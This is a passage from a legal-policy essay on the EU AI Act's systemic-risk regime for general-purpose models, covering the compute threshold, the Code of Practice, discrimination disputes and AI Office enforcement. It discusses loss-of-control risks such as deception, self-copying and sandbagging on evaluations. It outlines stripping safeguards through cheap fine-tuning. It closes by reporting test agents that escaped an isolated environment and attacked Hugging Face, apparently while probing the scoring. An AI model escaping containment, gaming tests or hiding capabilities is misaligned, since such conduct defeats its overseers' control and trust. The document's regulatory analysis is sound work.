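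The guidelines also exclude the computation that went into a parent model used for distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. This exclusion matters more than the others, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. This may cover a provider's distilled versions of its own frontier model, but it does not cover a company that distils a competitor's model.

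Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The margin makes no difference for models well above or below the threshold.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so they usually know early. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training computation before the main training run starts. A company whose estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission then. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep monitoring its use of computation throughout the model's development. The notification states the amount of computation to two significant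 figures and explains the method.

On the wording of Article 51, a model belongs to the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, however little computation went into it, and its provider then has the extra duties. But under the guidelines, only computation (or the modification of a model already in the category) triggers the duty to notify until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. A provider could therefore have the extra duties without having to notify anyone. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* is broader, telling providers to report when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

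With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the best, either because it turned out mediocre despite the large amount of computation used or because it was trained for a narrow range of tasks. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the guidelines advise it to also describe the architecture, data and training methods. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which becomes harder the further the model exceeds 10²⁵.

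A provider cannot remove its model from the systemic-risk category by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risk and the safeguards are a way of managing it. This is sensible, because safeguards can fail or be removed. If they were enough for an exemption, the most careful companies would no longer have to keep checking whether their precautions work.

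The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission is considering the provider's arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must hear the provider, give it access to the file and state its reasons. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must report again if the facts change substantially.

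### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. If the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. If the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

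Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, reach in the internal market, and the number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Carey objects that the annex does not specify whether a model must satisfy all the criteria or only some, or how to weigh them against each other. The objection is fair, although competition authorities also work with lists of factors and are not expected to apply a formula.

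The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report on the Act's first months of enforcement.

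If the model behind the ten employers' hiring tools is modest in capability but widely used, only designation might bring it under the Act's systemic-risk rules. The word "impact" in Article 51 and the annex's figure of 10,000 business users support designating it. Article 3(65) weighs against this because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which such a model lacks. A provider challenging the designation in court would have a respectable case, and the Commission may prefer to use the power on capable models that fell just below the threshold.

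### Companies that modify or import a model

Fine-tuning another company's model is cheap and common, so it would make little sense to treat every company that does it as a model developer. The European Commission therefore regards a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company that becomes a provider in this way must notify the Commission if the original model had systemic risk, because the modified model is presumed to have it too.

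If a company retrains the whole model, using a third of the original compute means training on about a third of the original tokens, because compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would take less than a thousandth of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

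A company that cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original had systemic risk. A company can also bring a smaller model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by training it further. If it spends another 4 × 10²⁴ operations on the 70-billion-parameter model, it has used more than a third of the original computation. The total is then about 1.03 × 10²⁵, because the count includes the training of weights that the new model takes over.

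The one-third test is poorly suited to catching the removal of safeguards, because anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests using very little computation. Recital 110 lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk, but a company relying on the one-third figure alone would conclude that it had no new obligations. The Commission could still treat such a modification as significant, since the guidelines call the test indicative and the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case.

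A company can also become a model's provider because of where it sells a product. Suppose an American developer clearly excludes the use of its model in the Union, and a start-up nevertheless builds the model into an app that it sells in Germany. The start-up then counts as the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, the start-up takes on duties designed for a frontier laboratory, even though it did not train the model.

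### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but its computation threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. As the technology advances, the threshold matches the definition less well. Developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation, so models below the threshold can do what once took far more. The most advanced models also use ever more computation, so a model just above the threshold may be far less capable than they are and still fall into the category.

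Carey concentrates on the models that the threshold misses, arguing that the threshold gives the false impression that models below it are harmless and that risk grows in step with computation. A developer could also shift effort from training to inference, the computation a model performs while answering, to get a more capable system from a model that looks small. The Act counts only computation used before deployment, so this argument has become stronger as companies have taught models to reason at length before they answer.

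Carey's other example is weaker. Carey argues that a model trained below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure. That is true in the ordinary sense of "systemic risk", but the risk would come from where the model is used. The Act addresses such uses through its high-risk tier, although that tier's duties will not apply until December 2027.

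In reply, the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate reasonably easily. A better defence is that developers can estimate compute before training begins, while benchmark results exist only afterwards. According to recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only once it is on the market, so a regulator that waited for certainty about them would learn about dangerous models late. The presumption is also only a starting point, since a provider can rebut it and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

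For the same reason, Carey goes too far in arguing that the threshold, the most predictable part of the scheme, offers companies no certainty about the future. The criticism applies much better to the phrase "most advanced models", which the Commission says refers to no fixed level and will change in meaning as capabilities increase. A permanent level would soon be out of date, but a company with a strong model below 10²⁵ has little guidance on whether its model counts as one of the most advanced.

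Another concern about the moving standard, raised by Hacker and colleagues, is that a dangerous model may leave the category when a competitor releases a better one. The procedure makes this less likely than it sounds for models above the threshold. Under Article 52, a provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, which then compares the model with the best ones at that time. The Act provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. A model does not leave the category simply because others are now better, but many would leave at once if the Commission raised the threshold.

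### The debate over the threshold in 2026

Outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations, because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Carey reports around 25 in 2025, all from private companies, and 63 models at the 10²⁴ level as of December 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

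The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained in November 2025 that the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to the AI Act, missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". Companies that want to avoid the extra duties have an interest in a higher threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had also called for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

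An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. This order is questionable. A threshold of 10²⁶ would free the 405-billion-parameter model and many others that are no longer at the frontier, and let the AI Office concentrate on the most capable ones. But it would also widen the range in which small, efficient models go unnoticed. The case for a higher threshold is much stronger if the Commission adds benchmarks for models below it at the same time, as Article 51 allows.

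The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned. Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a copy checked against the official consolidated text, shows no change since the Act's adoption, so the threshold is still 10²⁵. Arab48 reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, pointing to the scientific panel's recommendations and to rules that cover a model's whole life cycle.

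### The gap between model and system

Carey also criticises the Act for attaching systemic risk to models, arguing that the harm occurs through the systems built on them. A model's provider has a long list of duties, while a company that builds a general-purpose product on the model has mainly transparency duties, unless the product falls into a high-risk class. Carey calls this a regulatory blind spot.

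The European Commission points to recital 97 of the AI Act, under which the rules for models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. When OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, it therefore has to assess the systemic risks of a model that it knows people will use in a chatbot. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models, so a single authority can examine both the model and the system.

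This works less well when the two layers belong to different companies. Suppose a software firm rents access to a frontier model and connects it to a web browser, a payment account and a program that keeps it working on a task for days. The resulting system can do things that the model could not do in a chat window. Because the firm has done no training, it has used no computation that counts towards the one-third test and does not become a provider of the model. The model's developer must consider foreseeable uses but may not know about this one. Annex XIII mentions autonomy and access to tools, so the drafters saw the problem, but they made these grounds for classifying the model and gave no corresponding duty to the firm that adds the tools. Carey is right about this gap, which grows as companies use models to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

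### Who decides what the risk is

Carey's broadest claim is that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about AI rather than reducing it. Lawmakers did not know what the most advanced models might do, so they created a category and left others to supply its content later. Carey compares this with European fishing law, which regulated the mesh of nets so that small fish could escape. The rule followed the science of its day, but experts later questioned whether it was wise to take the large fish and leave the small ones to breed. When a law relies on expert knowledge, the experts may later change their minds.

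The example can just as well support the Act's design. If the science may change, it helps that the Commission can revise the threshold and criteria without a new law. Carey replies that each revision responds to models that already exist, so the law is always late. This is true of nearly all regulation of new technology, and Carey does not propose leaving the models unregulated. The objection is strongest where the Commission could revise the threshold or criteria but does not.

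It is a more serious problem if companies decide for themselves what counts as a systemic risk. The Act does not let them decide whether their models belong in the category, though it relies on their own estimates of computation, which the AI Office can check. But once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider assesses what the risks are and how serious they are. The Act names the interests to protect without explaining what would count as a systemic threat to them, for example to fundamental rights. Carey expects developers to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests, and points to a draft of the Code of Practice that moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to one for "potential consideration".

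Model developers helped draft that Code, alongside academics, civil society groups and others, more than a thousand participants in all. The developers' influence is a reason for suspicion, but industry is not alone in having reasons to prefer measurable risks. An outside evaluator can test whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack and repeat the test on the next version. No comparable test exists for the slow erosion of public debate. Requiring companies to assess that erosion might produce the kind of paperwork that Liberties and EPD found among the platforms, but without a requirement companies have little reason to look for it.

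## What providers must do: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies a detailed procedure but largely leaves companies to decide how much risk to accept.

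### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must comply with Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the text in force since July 2026, lists four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

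Article 53 mainly requires providers to describe their models. A provider that accurately documents its model's tendency to give bad medical advice complies with the article on that point, even if it does nothing to reduce it.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (RGPD, *Article 55*), whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. They must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

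The word "development" is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Companies that sign the Code avoid the problem by agreeing to start assessing risks while they are still training the model.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

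### From the safety framework to the decision to proceed

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns Article 55. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the Code, among them Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 had accused Germany and France of trying to torpedo the rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety chapter into ten commitments.

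A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, a standing document that covers all its models in the category. In it, the company describes how it assesses risks, which risks it considers acceptable and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

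During development, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it sets in advance, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computation. It carries out a full assessment before release.

The full assessment begins with identifying risks. Every signatory must examine the four risks specified in the Code. It must also draw up its own list, starting from possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide which of these risks are systemic under Article 3(65). For each risk that remains, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about, tests the model, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be.

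The company compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, these must include *tiers*, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must always allow a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or safeguards fail.

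Under the Code, each signatory sets its own risk tiers and explains why the risk from its model is acceptable. This is understandable, since there was no agreed scale of dangerous capabilities in 2025. But two companies with equally capable models can set different tiers and both follow the Code.

A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or expects that it soon will not, it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold the model, restrict access or withdraw it from the market. The company makes this decision alone, and the AI Office does not license the release.

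### What the AI Office and outside evaluators see

The company explains its decision in a *model report*, which it must submit to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It compares the risks with and without safeguards and describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether the reported scores match what the model did.

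A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its main reasons. The AI Office may therefore not see the case for releasing a model until the day the public starts using it. It is better informed after release, because the company must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasoning. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

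Both the company's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and may not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them adequate time, information and computing power. After release, it must give suitable independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow a few basic rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

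Companies can skip outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when a company searches early for qualified testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then count the missing test as an additional uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which means among other things that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before July 2025 and never went through the Code's assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This spares companies from retesting old models, but it assumes that the models on sale in mid-2025 were safe enough.

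Under the Code, whoever monitors the risks at board level should not also be responsible for research or products, and companies should not punish employees who report risks to the authorities. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail and can ask the AI Office for help with outside testing, which partly addresses German companies' 2023 complaint about compliance costs.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

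Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) sets deadlines that depend on the harm the model directly or indirectly contributed to.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
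| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code gives companies less time to report a stolen model than a death. This order of deadlines makes sense if the purpose is to contain damage that is still spreading, since a thief can copy a model within hours and a power grid failure can shut down hospitals. The Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not specifically mention cybersecurity breaches, so the Code goes beyond the wording of the law on this point.

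The deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. When another company has built the model into its own product, the provider may learn of an incident late or never. The provider therefore has to tell those companies and their users how to report incidents, and to search media reports, research papers and incident databases itself. It updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report analysing the causes within 60 days.

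### The four risks every signatory must assess

The first risk is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident with such materials. The company must consider whether the model makes this possible for people who previously lacked the skill, and whether it would let experts do more damage.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The possible causes listed in the Code include a model that deceives its operators, copies itself, resists changes to its goals or improves other AI systems on its own. This risk is hard to test for because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly in it, which researchers call sandbagging. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability being tested. The Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art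 techniques to reduce the risk of sandbagging, but no technique can yet rule it out.

Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, especially critical ones. A model can contribute by finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, or running many attacks at once.

Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. Samwald and colleagues are most concerned about persuasion over long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. A chatbot that spends weeks trying to persuade thousands of voters individually clearly fits this definition. A false news story written with a model's help and posted online fits less well, although the first draft of the Code had listed large-scale disinformation as a separate risk.

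### Cyber offence from start to finish

Suppose a company is training a model that is good at writing software. The company's framework defines three tiers of cyber-offence capability. A first-tier model can explain known vulnerabilities, a second-tier model can break into an ordinary company network without human help, and a third-tier model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and attack many of them at once. The current model is in the first tier, and the company expects to reach the second within a year.

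Halfway through training, an automated test shows that the new model has suddenly become better at hacking. The company brings forward part of the full assessment. It must treat cyber offence as a relevant risk because the Code specifies it. In one of the company's scenarios, a criminal group uses the model to shut down hospital networks in several countries. The company then collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks, the views of security experts and the abilities of rival models.

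The evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could. If a criminal group could connect the model to hacking tools, let it work for days or retrain it to stop refusing, the evaluators have to try the same. A model that refuses every suspicious request in a chat window may therefore still be placed in the second tier. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

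The company next estimates the risk. Suppose it expects 20 groups to attempt such an attack within a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success without the model and 4 per cent with an unprotected version. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) to about 56 per cent (1 − 0.96²⁰). With safeguards that reduce each group's chance to 2 per cent, it is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). But if one group publishes a way around the safeguards, all the others can use it, and the probability returns to about 56 per cent. The safety margin has to allow for this kind of shared failure.

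These numbers are invented, and the Code does not require any. A company may instead rate the risk "moderate", which would make its judgement harder to check, since an official can ask for the evidence behind an assumed 2 per cent chance. The Code also leaves open whether 33 per cent is acceptable and what the company should compare it with. If rival models already give attackers the same help, the company may argue that its own model adds almost nothing. Every developer could make this argument for every release while the total risk kept growing.

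The company in this example decides that it cannot release the model as it is. It filters requests and answers, trains the model to refuse certain tasks and gives only vetted security firms access to its strongest hacking functions. These restrictions can also hinder defenders, who use the same abilities to find and close vulnerabilities, and the Code encourages methods that preserve such uses. The evaluators then attack the safeguards. The company assesses the risk again, this time finds it acceptable and explains why in the model report.

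The filters are of little use if somebody steals the model, because a thief can run it without them. The company must therefore state which attackers its security should withstand. These include insiders, among them the AI models themselves, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. The Code does not name state intelligence services, which can spend far more, so the company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one.

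After release, the company looks for signs of misuse in known malware and online forums. If the model helps criminals carry out a serious attack on a hospital's network, the company must report it within five days of learning of the model's role, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The incident also gives the company grounds to revise the model report, because the original justification may no longer hold.

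### The dispute over discrimination

Discrimination is not among the four specified risks. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that the first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks companies were to consider. The third draft, published by the European Commission on 11 March 2025, listed threats to non-discrimination and to democratic processes only "for potential consideration". According to a drafters' note quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, risk tiers were mandatory for the selected risks and optional for all others, so a company would have had to define a limit for cyberattacks but not for discrimination.

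On 25 March, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, which Meyer published in full. Five were members of the European Parliament: the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak of the Dutch Greens, and three Germans, Axel Voss (CDU), Svenja Hahn (FDP) and Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens). Two others, Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov, had since left Parliament, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the final talks for the Council. The three Germans' parties disagreed about much else in the Act.

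The eight called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the category with the question of which risks providers must assess. A model belongs in the category because of its capabilities or reach. Its provider must then assess all systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, without a further test of whether they are serious enough. In a separate letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups also objected that providers would no longer have to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

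The drafters' main reason was that other laws dealt with these risks better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights organisation CDT, quotes their list of these laws: the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms. CDT also inferred that the drafters had read Article 3(65) narrowly, as covering only risks that result from the most advanced capabilities. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wanted more generally to avoid burdens disproportionate to their purpose.

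CDT's answer to the main reason is convincing. Many products built on a general-purpose model are not high-risk under the Act, so its rules on discrimination do not cover them. The maker of a high-risk product has to manage only the risks it can reduce through the product's design or technical information, and it usually cannot remove a bias from somebody else's model. Under the DSA, only very large platforms and search engines have to assess systemic risks. The designation of ChatGPT in August 2026 narrowed this gap in the DSA for one service, but the postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 widened the gap in the Act. CDT also points out that companies must report infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents, so it is odd to let them choose whether to look for such risks beforehand.

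The drafters had the better case on the wording of the definition. The politicians' letter cited the interests protected in Article 3(65) but left out the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT argued that bias can meet this condition, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against it. This is evidence that bias can grow with a model's size. But the smaller models may have been prejudiced too, in which case, on a narrow reading, the risk would not be specific to the most capable models. The politicians do have some support in Recital 110, which names harmful bias.

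Benifei suspected that pressure from the Trump administration had contributed to the change. According to Tech Policy Press, a participant in a workshop on the Code argued that Europe would miss out on AI innovation unless it reduced the requirements. Neither account establishes why the drafters changed the list. Marietje Schaake, a drafter and former member of the European Parliament, responded to the letter by promising to work with all sides on the final version.

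The final Code is a compromise. It does not restore discrimination to the list of specified risks, but companies can no longer ignore it. When a signatory draws up its own list of possible risks, it must consider fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The section on harmful manipulation also mentions damage to democratic processes. The model report must describe how the company decided which of these risks were systemic, which gives the AI Office reasoning it can challenge.

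If the ten employers' hiring tools all ran on the same frontier model, its provider would therefore have to consider discrimination. The provider could take the model's wide use into account, since the Code lists reach among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. But it could also conclude that older models are just as biased and drop the risk before any testing. Outside evaluators would then not have to test for it either, because their task covers only the risks the provider has identified.

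CDT had also criticised the third draft for making secrecy the default, and the final text changed little on this point. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outside researchers may never learn that a company considered the risk of discrimination and set it aside.

Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and his Irish colleague Michael McNamara, who chair Parliament's working group on the AI Act, nevertheless welcomed the Code as a "first level of protection" but worried about how companies would apply it. They urged all providers to sign the Code in full and acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped its drafting, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

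### Who signed, and what signing brings

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as two German companies, Aleph Alpha and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

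Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. By 30 July 2025 Meta had already refused to sign, as *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* noted at the time. The number of signatures overstates the reach of the safety chapter, since many of the smaller companies probably have no model in the systemic-risk category and took on little extra work by accepting its commitments. The drafters had assumed that only a few companies would have such models.

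Companies have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they meet those duties, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses individually. Refusing to sign therefore does not free Meta from any evaluation duty, but Meta has to devise its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is good enough.

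The advantage is limited because only a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption that a company complies. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could complete every step, set its tiers too generously and still breach Article 55.

The Code may still matter beyond the companies that signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere. The Commission is also likely to have the Code's procedure in mind when it judges the methods of companies that did not sign.

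## The AI Office's powers and the agent incidents of 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after Article 55 began to apply, the European Commission gained the power to investigate companies and fine them for breaching it. On 21 July, OpenAI had announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without waiting for a person. The incident became the AI Office's first big case, and a difficult one, because the Act was written mainly for models that companies have already put on sale.

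### From a request for information to a fine

Under Article 88, only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to step in. A company that builds products on another company's model can file a complaint under Article 89, for example that the model's developer withheld documentation. The complaint does not determine liability, but it can give the AI Office the facts to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

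The AI Office usually begins by requesting information. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. In its request, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the powers to demand documents, commission evaluations and impose fines among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

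Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. It can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given it serious grounds for concern. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. Neither would have much effect once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. A provider can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

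The Commission can impose a fine before completing all these steps. Article 101 applies to any provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out an ordered measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million, half the maximum under the DSA. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

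### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The 2024 Act left supervision of most AI *systems* to national authorities, but the AI Office could supervise a system developed by the same company as its model. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 made the AI Office the sole supervisor of such systems. According to Mondaq, these now include systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, as well as AI systems built into the very large platforms and search engines designated under the DSA. National authorities keep jurisdiction over law enforcement, border management, the judiciary and financial institutions, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

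The AI Office therefore has two separate grounds for supervising ChatGPT, since OpenAI built it on its own model and the Commission has designated it. If a Munich software company builds a hiring tool on the same model, German authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into the platform X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Under the new division of work, the Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for Grok on X.

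The AI Office now has stronger powers over systems than over models in one respect. Mondaq describes powers under a new Article 75a to inspect company premises and interview staff, but only for systems. When the AI Office investigates a model, it has to rely on documents and its own evaluations. This is odd, because the best evidence of what went wrong in a test may be the messages the people running it sent each other at the time.

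### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to find the limit of the models' abilities. It described the test environment as highly isolated, but the models reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

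Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew who was behind it, and said an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. According to the company's statement, the models had been trying to achieve the goal of the test (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

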